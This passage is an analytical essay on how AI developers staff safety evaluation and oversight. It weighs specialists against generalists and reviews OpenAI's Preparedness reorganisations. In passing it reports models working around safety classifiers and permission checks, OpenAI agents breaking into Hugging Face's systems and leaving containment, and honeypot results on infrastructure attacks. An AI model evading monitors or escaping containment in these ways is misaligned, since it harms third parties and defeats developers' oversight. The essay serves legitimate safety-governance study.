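# Career structures for safety evaluation and oversight staff at AI developers: generalists and specialists

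## What do these staff do, and what can "rotation" mean?

Companies that build large AI models employ people to find out whether those models are dangerous and to advise on what to do about it. Some test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Others attack the model's safeguards, monitor how it behaves once people are using it, or write the safety report that the company publishes with the model. The field is young. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, handles catastrophic risks under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose change log goes back only to September 2023.

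A career structure determines how long evaluation and oversight staff stay with one subject, whether they move to other work and come back, and who promotes them. Auditors, bank supervisors and safety inspectors faced these questions long before AI developers did. AI developers have to choose whether to keep these staff in one specialism or move them between functions, and "move" can mean several quite different things. The drawbacks of a move also depend heavily on the person's job.

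### From training to release

Claude Mythos 5.1 is a convenient model to follow because its safety report, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), covers most of the stages. Anthropic released the model on 1 September 2026 in two forms with the same weights (the numbers that training produces). Fable 5.1 is for general use, and Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, is for vetted users. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, and its documents give more detail about some jobs that Anthropic describes only briefly.

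Anthropic starts testing a model before training ends. It takes snapshots of the model at several points, including a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, and domain evaluators run evaluations on them, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic wants to know whether the model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and whether it could replace the rare experts a team would need to make a new one. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable.

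Interpreting such scores takes knowledge of the subject. In another test, the model has to design DNA fragments that evade screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA. Anthropic intends to retire that test because it increasingly doubts that a good score has much to do with whether the design would work biologically. An evaluator needs to know a fair amount of virology to have that doubt.

Engineers build the tests and keep them working as models change, and this upkeep can affect the results. Anthropic recently updated a virology exam so that newer models could take it with their reasoning settings switched on. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their ranking. Anthropic regards the differences as too small to matter, which seems reasonable, but someone who saw only the ranking would not know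 that the test had changed. OpenAI rebuilt a test for a different reason. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and the company worried that the test material had leaked into training. It therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that had become public more recently.

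Red-teamers try to make a model or its safeguards fail, so that colleagues can fix the weakness. The term comes from military exercises by way of cybersecurity, and its meaning in AI is loose. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, drew on a workshop of academics, officials and company staff and noted that people often use "red-teaming" interchangeably with measuring what a model can do. Anthropic's "expert red teaming", for example, is mostly evaluation by the definitions above, although the people doing it need to think like attackers. Specialists developed catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rated from 0 to 4 how much the model had added. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. The biology experts' median was 2, the score for a model that saves an expert meaningful time.

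One job at OpenAI can include both halves. The company's *Red Team Specialist* advertisement, for a post in cybersecurity, describes finding out what its models could do for real attackers and whether the safeguards hold up against increasingly sophisticated ones. The same person builds automated tests and writes risk assessments for the security, research, product and policy teams. CSET points out that red-teaming can prove that a model has a weakness but cannot prove that it has none.

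Monitoring staff start work when employees begin using the model inside the company, and they continue after release. At Anthropic, monitoring of internal use found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers (programs that flag or block dangerous exchanges) or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. OpenAI monitors all work in which Astra uses tools, and the system pages people who can stop the job, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI also made internal use conditional on certain alignment tests, which check whether the model respects its restrictions. The person on call for these pages may therefore have to interrupt a colleague's training run, which takes a different kind of authority from an evaluator's.

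Incident staff take over when something has gone wrong. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes teams that contain an incident, look for its root cause and sometimes write a retrospective. They receive reports from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Their findings can lead to new tests. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI used the hardest tasks from that evaluation to build "honeypots", traps that show whether a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 56% of simulated runs without production safeguards, and Astra, a later model, never did. OpenAI cautioned in a later revision of the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

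This work reaches decision-makers mostly in writing. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model and, every three to six months, a Risk Report that covers all its current models. Under Anthropic's policy, its subject experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report, and colleagues then look for gaps in the method and evidence. Writing these documents takes judgement as well as compiling, because staff sometimes have to connect a problem in one field, such as cybersecurity, to an argument in another, such as alignment. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophe from a misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' intentions, as "low", up from "very low" previously. It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

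At the end of the process, a few senior people advise on release or decide it. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for the policy, approve the Risk Report and judge whether development or deployment plans can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in choosing directors. OpenAI separates advice from decisions more sharply. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company reviews one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, judges how much risk remains and makes a recommendation. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its leadership can accept or reject that advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

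Elsewhere the chain is less clear. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve developers against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and found it unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. They scored documents, and a company may have clearer rules in practice. Still, an evaluator at one of these firms could struggle to say whose decision their work informs.

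The term "oversight staff" covers employees who monitor models, review risk evidence, or advise on whether the company may train a model further or release it. Evaluators and red-teamers supply much of the evidence that oversight staff use. On a small team, one person may do both jobs.

### Specialists and generalists

A specialist is someone whose work and career stay in one risk domain or method, such as biology, cybersecurity or interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings). A generalist works across several domains or functions, and colleagues value them for connecting these. The definitions concern careers more than tasks, so a virologist who spends a month helping to write a system card is still a specialist. On the path just described, domain evaluators are the most likely to be specialists. People who write a whole Risk Report, and members of a group like OpenAI's, need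 at least some of a generalist's range.

"Generalist" has another meaning in AI safety hiring, where recruiters and job-seekers often use it for people in operations, organisation-building or research management, which are largely non-technical roles. A shortage of generalists in that sense has no direct bearing on whether a biosecurity evaluator should learn cybersecurity. Anthropic's system card uses the word in a third way. In an exercise on a crop disease, the "generalists" were microbiologists with doctorates, whom most people would call specialists, but who had not specialised in plant pathology.

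Many jobs fall between generalist and specialist. For its cyber red-teaming post, OpenAI wants substantial depth in either cybersecurity or model evaluation, and enough fluency in the other to work across both. A developer could employ many specialists of this kind without rotating anyone.

### Four kinds of move

People use "rotation" for at least four kinds of move. In assignment rotation, a person keeps the same specialism but examines a different product, team or company. Domain rotation moves an evaluator from one risk domain to another, for example from biology to cybersecurity. Functional rotation moves someone between oversight and other work, such as model training, product or policy. A secondment is a temporary posting to another organisation, from which the person is expected to return.

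| Move | Skill | Contacts | Reporting line | What is reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment rotation | Kept | Professional contacts kept; new people to examine | Usually kept | Familiarity with one product and the people who built it |
| Domain rotation | Testing method kept; much subject knowledge loses its use | Colleagues kept; outside experts mostly new | May change with the team | Command of the subject, and standing among its experts |
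| Functional rotation | Partly kept | Kept, but former colleagues may now examine the person's work, or the reverse | Changes | What the person's manager rewards |
| Secondment | Kept | Kept, with new ones added | Day-to-day manager changes; employer does not | Daily surroundings, until the return |

Anthropic's biology panel offers a weak example of assignment rotation. Some of its red-teamers had already evaluated Mythos 5 when they evaluated Mythos 5.1, and they rated the newer model as equivalent or lower. They were working on the same subject with a different model. The example is weak because both models come from the same company, and changing models resets much less than changing companies would. An employee who evaluates every Claude model in turn has the same client for each new assignment.

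Domain rotation is harder to illustrate because AI developers have not published a clear case. OpenAI's red-teaming post is the closest example, since the company looks for an interest in "developing further depth outside your primary area". But a security researcher who learns to build model evaluations there still uses their security knowledge every day. If the same researcher moved to pathogen risks, they would use little of that knowledge and would depend for some time on others to tell them when a test result made no biological sense.

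In one case of functional rotation, OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Madry, the head of its catastrophic-risk team, Preparedness, to a job on AI reasoning less than a year after announcing the team, according to the news item *OpenAI is looking for a new Head of Preparedness*. If such a move is permanent, "transfer" is the better word. Anthropic made a smaller, temporary move for Mythos 5.1, when its in-house STEM Fellows, who have their own scientific expertise, helped with red-teaming for the first time.

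In another arrangement, the same person holds an oversight post and a senior technical post at once. When Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, the role went from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer.

Secondments from AI developers are again hard to document. An example would be a biology evaluator who spends six months at a government testing institute and then returns to the same team. The STEM Fellows were also on loan, but they never left the company. An embedded evaluator, by contrast, is an outside assessor who works inside an AI developer for a period under an access agreement. That person's pay and promotion normally depend on someone other than the developer, whereas a seconded employee still depends on the developer for promotion.

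These distinctions matter because most research on rotation comes from other professions, and each study covers one kind of move. In auditing, for example, many countries require the partner who leads a company's audit to hand over to another partner after some years. The departing partner then audits other companies, with the same training and usually at the same firm. If that rule improves audits, the result supports assignment rotation, but it gives an AI developer no reason to send its biosecurity evaluators to the product team. Even the support for assignment rotation applies only partly to AI developers, because the audit partner gets a new client while the in-house evaluator keeps the same employer. Similarly, if people who change fields make more mistakes, that is evidence against domain rotation, but it doesn't justify leaving one evaluator with one model family for ten years.

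Five considerations affect the choice: depth, fresh judgement, independence, coordination and retention. An evaluator who stays with one subject should get better at telling a real danger from a flaw in the test, but someone who has cleared several versions of a model may stop checking the parts that have always been fine. Friendship, shared ambitions or the hope of a job with those they oversee can also shift overseers' judgement towards those people's interests, which is called capture. A release decision has to combine findings from biology, cybersecurity and alignment, so someone involved needs to understand more than one of these fields. Under any arrangement, evaluators who find their work dull or their promotion blocked can leave and take their expertise with them.

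## How have AI developers staffed safety evaluation?

OpenAI's staffing history is the best documented, because reporters have followed its reorganisations closely and the company has answered some of their questions. Most of that record concerns a few senior people around the time they changed jobs, so it is good evidence of how OpenAI has treated its top safety posts but much weaker evidence of how long a biology evaluator or a red-teamer stays in one job.

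### The heads of Preparedness at OpenAI

OpenAI created its Preparedness team in 2023 to track catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. The team initially covered cybersecurity, persuasion, models acting autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its head, Aleksander Madry, was a professor on leave from MIT, where he had directed a machine-learning centre and helped run a forum on AI policy. OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning in July 2024 without announcing it, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. A former senior employee told the newsletter that Madry had been the only person in a safety role at OpenAI with any real power. If this one anonymous opinion is right, his authority did not automatically pass to his successor.

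Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over that month, while Tejal Patwardhan, a 2020 Harvard graduate, managed the team's daily work. Quiñonero Candela stayed in the role for about eight months. In April 2025 he announced on LinkedIn that he had become an "intern" three weeks earlier on a team building healthcare applications. He had moved into management in 2009, had not contributed code for 11 years and wanted to build things again. OpenAI said that he had worked closely on the second version of its Preparedness Framework, which it published the day after his announcement. He later moved to lead recruiting, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025).

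For most of the following year, Preparedness had no dedicated permanent head. A spokesperson told Obsolete in April 2025 that the work was now divided among teams focusing on capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations. The Safety Advisory Group, which advises OpenAI's leadership on release, took over all the governance. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, chaired the group.

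The group's leadership rotates on one-year terms, which the spokesperson said would balance "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with "fresh and timely perspectives". The rule applies to the leader, who has to weigh evidence from every domain, but not to the people who produce that evidence. Agarwal had led the group for about two months when the spokesperson made the statement, so her term would have ended in early 2026 if OpenAI kept to the schedule. She left the company in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

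In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head of Preparedness at a base salary of $550,000. The broad role involved developing threat models (accounts of how a model could lead to harm), running capability evaluations, setting risk thresholds and deciding when a model needed more safeguards or tighter limits on its use. OpenAI asked for experience in large technical systems, security, risk analysis or safety governance. A security engineer or a risk manager could have applied, but either would have had to rely on other people for much of the biology.

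OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026. He ran Preparedness for about five months, then moved to working on the implications of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

| Head of Preparedness | In post | Length | Next work at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
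| Aleksander Madry | 2023 to July 2024 | Under a year | AI reasoning |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 to about March 2025 | About 8 months | Healthcare applications, then recruiting |
| No dedicated permanent head | About March 2025 to February 2026 | About 11 months | |
| Dylan Scandinaro | February to July 2026 | About 5 months | Implications of self-improving AI |

All three men stayed at OpenAI after leaving the post, so their successors could at least have asked them questions. Madry and Quiñonero Candela moved between oversight and other work, while Scandinaro's move looks more like a generalist taking on a specialism. These moves don't amount to a rotation scheme. A scheme would normally have a handover date and a successor ready, but OpenAI took about eleven months to replace Quiñonero Candela.

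Tenures this short also make it hard to learn from experience. Someone who judges a model safe enough to release may not find out for a year whether they were right. By then, going by OpenAI's record, either someone else or no one would hold the job.

Madry left OpenAI in May 2026 to work on how AI could change the economy, and on 19 October he announced his return, as La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026) reported. He now works with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, on the pace and implications of AI progress and how they should affect OpenAI's strategy. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) noted that his return gives the company someone with direct experience of the Preparedness framework as it deals with its first model rated "Critical" for cyber capability.

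A defender of functional rotation could cite Madry as someone who knows both how to assess dangerous models and how reasoning models work, although his return was unplanned. He wrote that what he had thought was leaving turned out to be more of a sabbatical, and he came back because Pachocki asked him to. He took a strategy role rather than running evaluations.

### Teams that OpenAI dissolved earlier

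OpenAI has closed three other teams that worked on safety. It announced Superalignment in 2023 to work on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and dissolved it in May 2024 after both its leaders left. AGI Readiness, which studied whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), ended that October when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. According to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, its economic researchers joined OpenAI's new chief economist and the other staff went to various teams. Mission Alignment, which promoted the company's stated aim of making AGI benefit everyone, lasted about 16 months. OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026 and transferred its seven employees, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

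These teams did research and gave advice, and testing models before release was not their main job, so their closure is weak evidence of how many evaluators OpenAI had. The closures matter more to people deciding whether to specialise, because someone who intends to spend ten years on one problem may have to move after 16 months if their team is closed.

### The July 2026 reorganisation

Johannes Heidecke stayed in safety longer than any of the Preparedness heads. He joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and in 2024 became head of safety systems, a role that included preparedness evaluations. He left in July 2026 as part of a reorganisation. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, previously the head of alignment, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams, became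 interim head of safety systems under Glaese. According to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

Chen explained that safety staff should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches. He also said that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, so it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before", Gizmodo reported.

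The head of the Preparedness team was still in place when this news came out, but in mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI had given the team's responsibilities to senior staff in existing teams, the newspaper reported, with separate people in charge of areas such as cyber and biological risk. It described the change as part of a wider effort to streamline the company before it sold shares to the public.

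"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, adding that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carried the same statement. TNW had published its article without asking OpenAI for comment. It then added the denial at the top and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

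Both accounts say that senior people each take charge of one risk domain, but they disagree about whether those people and their staff still form a team. The disagreement may partly be about what "team" means, especially since OpenAI had already spread preparedness work across several groups in 2025. OpenAI's description is fair if the domain leads meet regularly, share staff and produce one assessment, while the newspaper's is closer to the truth if they sit in separate groups and share little besides a manager two or three levels up. OpenAI's statement confirms only that they have the same manager. The spokesperson did not name a successor to Scandinaro, and it is unclear whether his new work on self-improvement makes him one of the three leads.

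The statement weakens one criticism in TNW's original article, which described the people now responsible for these risks as working inside the teams that ship the product. If they all report to the head of safety, they are somewhat independent of product managers, although Jain's manager is responsible for research as well as safety.

### Domain leads or one team?

The main argument for domain leads is that they can act early. For example, a cyber lead who works alongside the people training a model could notice halfway through that it was getting much better at finding software flaws, and ask them to strengthen its sandbox (the closed environment in which it runs) before the next stage. An evaluator in a separate department might not see the model until it was nearly finished and had a launch date. Faster release cycles strengthen this argument, because a week-long handover takes up a larger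 share of a short cycle. According to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar case for the changes, saying that more capable systems needed stronger safeguards and closer links between research, safety, security and model development.

A central team can also become isolated. TNW described the danger of a department that files warnings nobody acts on, because the people writing the assessments are not the ones closest to the models. Many security departments have moved their analysts to work alongside engineers for the same reason. Domain leads are good for depth because a biologist who reports to another biologist has a manager who can tell whether a virology result makes sense.

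The case for one team rests largely on risks that cross domains. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, began in a cybersecurity evaluation, so it could belong to the cyber lead. But the agents also left their containment environment and did something nobody had asked for, which makes it a containment and alignment problem too. With a separate lead for each of these three areas, each could reasonably think that another was handling part of it. A single team with one head would have less excuse to miss it.

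OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, organises the company's safeguards by stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use a model internally, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. Cyber expertise is useful at every stage. During research, for example, the strength a sandbox needs depends on how well the model can hack. Because domains such as cyber span the stages, someone has to keep track of which expertise each stage needs.

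Splitting the work by domain therefore still requires generalists, and it leaves more of their work to a few senior people with many other duties, such as Jain and the members of the Safety Advisory Group. The people who write the safety reports also do some of it. David Robinson, who led that writing for 12 launches over three and a half years, left in October 2026 in protest at the company's safety culture, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. His replacement can read the old reports, but will have to work out again which arguments the evaluators found weak.

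A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete in 2025 that information about safety procedures was so divided up that they could never tell what the company had promised, whether it had kept those promises or who was working on them. This is one person's experience, and the account doesn't establish whether staff were better informed when Preparedness was a more unified team.

Critics also worry about independence. A safety team that reports to a research leader may find it harder to delay a model than one with its own route to the chief executive. When a launch date conflicts with an unfinished evaluation, a vice-president responsible for both can settle the matter alone, and senior colleagues may never hear of the disagreement. But she can also order researchers to fix a safety problem, while a separate head of safety might have to persuade them. The larger effect probably depends on what the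 company rewards her for. Outside scrutiny could help, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced embedded assessments by four outside organisations.

Arguments about the reorganisation often conflate whether to divide evaluators by domain with whether their senior manager should also run research. A company could have domain leads who all report to a risk executive outside research, or one undivided evaluation team that reports to the head of research. The Hugging Face example is evidence against dividing the work without a strong coordinator, but has no direct bearing on who that coordinator should report to. The worry about delaying a launch concerns the reporting line and would apply equally to an undivided team.

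OpenAI changed both within a few weeks, so its later record doesn't show which change had which effect. That August it slowed work on Astra after finding that the model might have reached the company's highest level of cyber risk. Evidently, someone in the new structure could still hold a model back. But OpenAI has not said who made the decision, and it was applying a framework written before the reorganisation. The attack happened under the old structure, while Preparedness still had a head, which is a reason to doubt that a central team is sufficient protection.

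I would put more weight on the coordination problem than on the name of the team.

OpenAI could deal with it under either arrangement by giving one person below Jain the main job of reading the domain assessments together and looking for gaps between them.

### Anthropic and other developers

Anthropic's published arrangements divide the work by subject at lower levels, much as OpenAI's do, and combine it under the Responsible Scaling Officer. Jared Kaplan was also chief science officer when he took that post, so Anthropic, too, has made one person responsible for both research and safety. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has a named executive whose duties the policy sets out.

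In August 2026 Anthropic transferred about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. This was an emergency functional rotation, far larger than any of the moves at OpenAI described above. Product engineers are a sensible choice for such work because they already know the systems that need fixing, so they could start on a faulty permission check much sooner than a new recruit.

Engineers could not move this quickly into every kind of safety work. A good product engineer can't judge after a few weeks whether a model's virology answer would work in a laboratory. The transfer is therefore a reason to keep some engineers ready to move into security, but offers little support for moving people in and out of biological evaluation. Its longer-term effect depends on whether the engineers return to product teams, which would then gain people who have seen how their code fails, or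 stay and simply enlarge Anthropic's security staff.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta can draw on the security and compliance departments of much larger companies, so OpenAI's history is a poor guide to how they staff safety evaluation. Comparing developers through their written policies is also difficult, because most policies give little detail about who is in charge of risk.

### Evaluators below the top

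At working level, teams are not always divided by type of risk. OpenAI places its cyber red-teaming post in Intelligence and Investigations, a group that detects and stops abuse of its products, whereas it advertised the head of Preparedness post in Safety Systems. The red-teamer also works on new ways of abusing AI agents and on flaws that outsiders report through a bounty programme. Someone in that job could work on a fair variety of problems without changing specialism.

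The reporting on OpenAI's reorganisations does not include evaluators' average tenure, their rate of transfer between domains or a written rotation policy. It therefore does not show whether the staff running the tests changed as often as their leaders, since a team could replace its head every eight months and still keep the same virologists for years.

Two rough counts suggest that turnover at OpenAI has at times been high. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left the company in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that of some 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, about 16 remained. Obsolete examined four papers that Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020 and found that five of the 29 authors who were then at OpenAI were still there in October 2024. Kokotajlo's figure is an estimate he made after leaving, and the second count includes people who built models as well as people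 who studied their risks. Both counts cover only departures from the company, so an evaluator who moved from biology to a product team would count as having stayed.

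## What is gained by keeping evaluators in one specialism?

When an evaluator leaves or changes subject, the company keeps the test code, scores and written reports but loses whatever the person knew and had never written down. This unwritten knowledge usually grows the longer an evaluator stays with one subject.

Much of the gain is knowledge of the threat. A biologist who has spent years on dangerous pathogens knows at which steps most people who try to make a weapon fail, so she can tell whether a model has helped with one of those steps or just repeated textbook material. A cybersecurity specialist knows which tools criminals already have, so he can judge whether a model's new technique would save them any time.

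Specialists also remember how earlier tests went wrong. A specialist may recall that last year's model scored badly because it refused a third of the questions, or that the answer key contained errors, and will check for these faults when a score seems odd.

Contacts take time to build too. A university virologist may answer a strange question the same afternoon for an evaluator she has worked with for five years, and the evaluator can tell from her reply whether she is sure or guessing. A successor who asked her the same question would probably get a slower, more guarded answer.

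### How a newcomer could misread a cyber test

Suppose a developer gives a new model 20 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and asks it to turn each one into a working attack. OpenAI built a similar test for GPT-6 Astra, but the results here are invented. The model succeeds on 3 of the 20. The evaluator is an able biologist who moved to the cyber team two months ago. He runs the test correctly, calculates the margin of error and writes that the model has little ability to attack browsers.

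A cyber specialist would want to read the records of the 17 failures first. In some of them, the model may have corrupted the browser's memory as an attacker would want, then run out of time. The scoring program counts only complete attacks, so these attempts would count as failures even if the model had done the hardest part. In others, the model may have had no debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program that a human attacker would use. One copy of the browser might already include the fix, in which case nobody could have succeeded. If problems like these explain ten of the failures, the test is very weak evidence of whether the model's true score is nearer 3 or 13.

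He could also overstate what the model can do. Suppose it succeeds on 18 flaws, and he reports that it can take over the computer of anyone who visits a malicious web page. V8's developers often publish a small program that triggers a flaw, with the fix or some time later, so the model may have seen the crucial step in training. Chrome also runs web pages in a restricted process, so an attacker who controls V8 usually needs a second flaw to reach the rest of the computer. This test didn't require one.

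The biologist could learn any of these facts in an afternoon, but he would first have to know that he needed them. A checklist would help with mistakes that colleagues have already made, but much less with new ones, because someone has to find a score suspicious before there is anything to add to the list. In his own field, he might well have doubted the score himself, as the Anthropic evaluators came to doubt their DNA-screening test.

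### Practice and variety in other jobs

Studies of other workers give some idea of how much practice in one kind of work is worth, although none of the jobs is very like an evaluator's. One of the largest, *Specialization and Variety in Repetitive Tasks* (Staats and Gino, 2012), found a clear long-run benefit from variety. It followed 111 people who processed home loans at Shinsei Bank in Japan over two and a half years, and analysed 598,393 tasks, which took just under three minutes each on average. The work had 17 stages, such as typing in part of a form or requesting a credit report. A computer system assigned the tasks, so managers weren't saving the more varied work for their best people.

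Within a single day, people worked faster if they stuck to one stage. By the hundredth task, someone who had done only one stage was about 3.7% quicker than average, compared with 2.3% for someone who had divided the day among four. But the researchers estimated that after 10,000 tasks, a worker with varied experience would be 23% faster than one who had stayed with a single stage. Boredom may explain part of this, and workers may also have carried useful tricks from one stage to another. Each switch slowed them down, but up to a point they got better at switching.

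The 23% figure is a poor guide to evaluation work because it measures speed at data entry. Quality varied too little for the researchers to study, and they distinguished these tasks from "knowledge work" such as science or surgery. All 17 stages also concerned the same product. A cyber evaluator who alternates between browsers, phones and cloud servers has roughly that kind of variety, while a biologist who moves to cybersecurity is making a much bigger change. The study is a decent argument for letting specialists vary their tasks within a domain, especially if they spend their days grading transcripts.

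Software maintenance is closer to evaluators' work, since a single bug took about two and a half days to resolve, according to Staats and Gino. *A Matter of Balance* analysed 5,711 maintenance tasks done by 88 people at an offshore support operation. Specialisation made them more productive. The effect of variety depended on how much they had, and too much could hold them back.

In surgery, as in safety evaluation, mistakes can be very serious. In *Accumulating a Portfolio of Experience*, researchers followed 71 heart surgeons through more than 6,500 operations in the ten years after a breakthrough procedure came into use. Experience of the procedure itself improved a surgeon's performance more than experience of related operations did. If evaluation works similarly, having tested models on chemistry will help someone test them on biology, but less than having already run the biology tests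 would. However, surgeons find out fairly soon whether a patient has survived, while evaluators often get no such feedback and so may learn less from each repetition.

### Skill that depends on the workplace

Some of what a specialist knows is useful only in one workplace. In a working paper, *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, Huckman and Pisano (2003) studied more than 38,000 heart bypass operations performed in Pennsylvania in 1994 and 1995 by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals. In an average quarter, about 30% of the surgeons operated at more than one hospital, so the researchers could compare the same surgeon's results at different hospitals at about the same time, after adjusting for how ill the patients were.

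The researchers found that practice at one hospital gave surgeons almost no benefit at another, so their skill was not fully portable. When surgeons had done one standard deviation more operations at a hospital in the previous quarter, their patients' risk of dying there was 0.34 percentage points lower, a large difference given that the typical predicted risk was 1.8%. A similar increase at other hospitals was associated with a drop of only 0.01 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. These results barely changed when the researchers allowed for earlier patient death rates for each surgeon and hospital.

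One explanation is that a surgeon who operates often with the same nurses and anaesthetists learns how they work. Another is that a hospital may give its best staff to the surgeon who brings in the most patients. Huckman and Pisano tried to separate the two explanations by accounting for each surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations. Practice at the hospital still mattered, but the difference between its effect and that of practice elsewhere was no longer statistically significant.

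Research on heart patients covered by Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, gives some support to the idea that colleagues perform better when they have worked together before. In *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance*, Yiqun Chen (2020) found that one standard deviation more shared work experience between the doctor performing a procedure and the doctors caring for the patient in hospital reduced deaths within 30 days by 10–13%.

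An evaluator who takes the same job at another AI developer is in a similar position to a surgeon at a second hospital. She still knows virology, but she doesn't yet know which engineer can explain a strange log entry or whose reassurances she should question. The move probably affects her less than it would a surgeon, because she can usually stop and ask, while a surgical team has to coordinate in minutes. A developer that reorganises its safety teams every few months can cause some of the same problems for people who change neither employer nor specialism.

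### The case for generalists

Some dangers, like the attack on Hugging Face, don't fit into one domain. A model might be moderately good at biology and very good at hacking. The biology team tests whether it can design DNA that gets past a supplier's screening, and the cyber team tests its hacking on browsers. The model might do moderately well on the first test and very well on the second, without either team asking whether it could break into the supplier's computers and switch the screening off. A generalist who knows both sets of tests is more likely to think of that.

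Much of an evaluator's method also transfers between domains. In any subject, evaluators have to elicit the model's best performance, check whether the answers were in its training data, and work out how much they can conclude from 20 tasks. A good evaluation engineer from any background might have noticed the missing debugger or the short time limit in the browser example. A developer could plausibly employ a few versatile engineers and pay outside virologists or hackers by the day when it needs subject knowledge.

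I think the best argument for generalists is that, with help from outside experts, they can provide most of what a specialist does for less money. But outside experts usually see only the exercise they are given. A permanent employee still has to choose the right exercise and recognise when an expert's puzzled remark means that the test is broken. Versatile engineers may also be less general than they look, because someone who spends ten years learning to test models well, in whatever subject, has specialised in a method.

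The gain from keeping evaluators in one specialism also depends on how fast people can learn a new field. In seven interviews and one written response, senior staff at AI safety organisations discussed hiring for operations, organisation-building and research management. Several thought that for most of these jobs, a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, whereas professional judgement and outside relationships take years and sometimes decades to build. They disagreed about research managers. One thought that a strong project manager without a research background would struggle, while another thought that seniority mattered more. At least one person who has run such an organisation doubts that weeks are enough without a lot of individual mentoring.

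The sample is tiny, and most of the organisations worked on governance or on building up the field, so it is weak evidence about evaluators at AI developers. If the pattern does hold for them, it suggests that an experienced virologist could learn fairly quickly how AI developers test models, which is a reason to recruit from outside the field. It gives much less reason to expect that an AI evaluator could acquire a virologist's judgement in the same time.

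### Does specialist knowledge go out of date?

Evidence from mathematics suggests that a fast-changing field favours specialists over adaptable generalists, even though specialist knowledge can take years to acquire and may then stop being useful. AI evaluation is such a field, since a test that every model fails one year may be useless the next.

*Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier* (Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili, 2019) uses the collapse of the Soviet Union as a natural experiment to compare how specialists and generalists coped with a sudden influx of new knowledge. Soviet mathematicians had made far more progress in some subfields than in others, and their government had kept much of the work from the outside world. When that work became available around 1990, mathematicians elsewhere gained a great deal of new material in fields such as integral equations and much less in others. The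 study uses the publications of 6,358 non-Soviet mathematicians between 1980 and 2000.

They measured breadth by dividing theoretical mathematics into 33 subfields and calculating each person's share of papers in each one before the collapse. The index is:

breadth = 1 − √(sum of the squared shares)

Someone who published in only one subfield scores 0, and someone who divided their papers equally between two subfields scores 0.29. Teodoridis and colleagues counted people who scored 0 as specialists and the broadest tenth, who scored above 0.29, as generalists.

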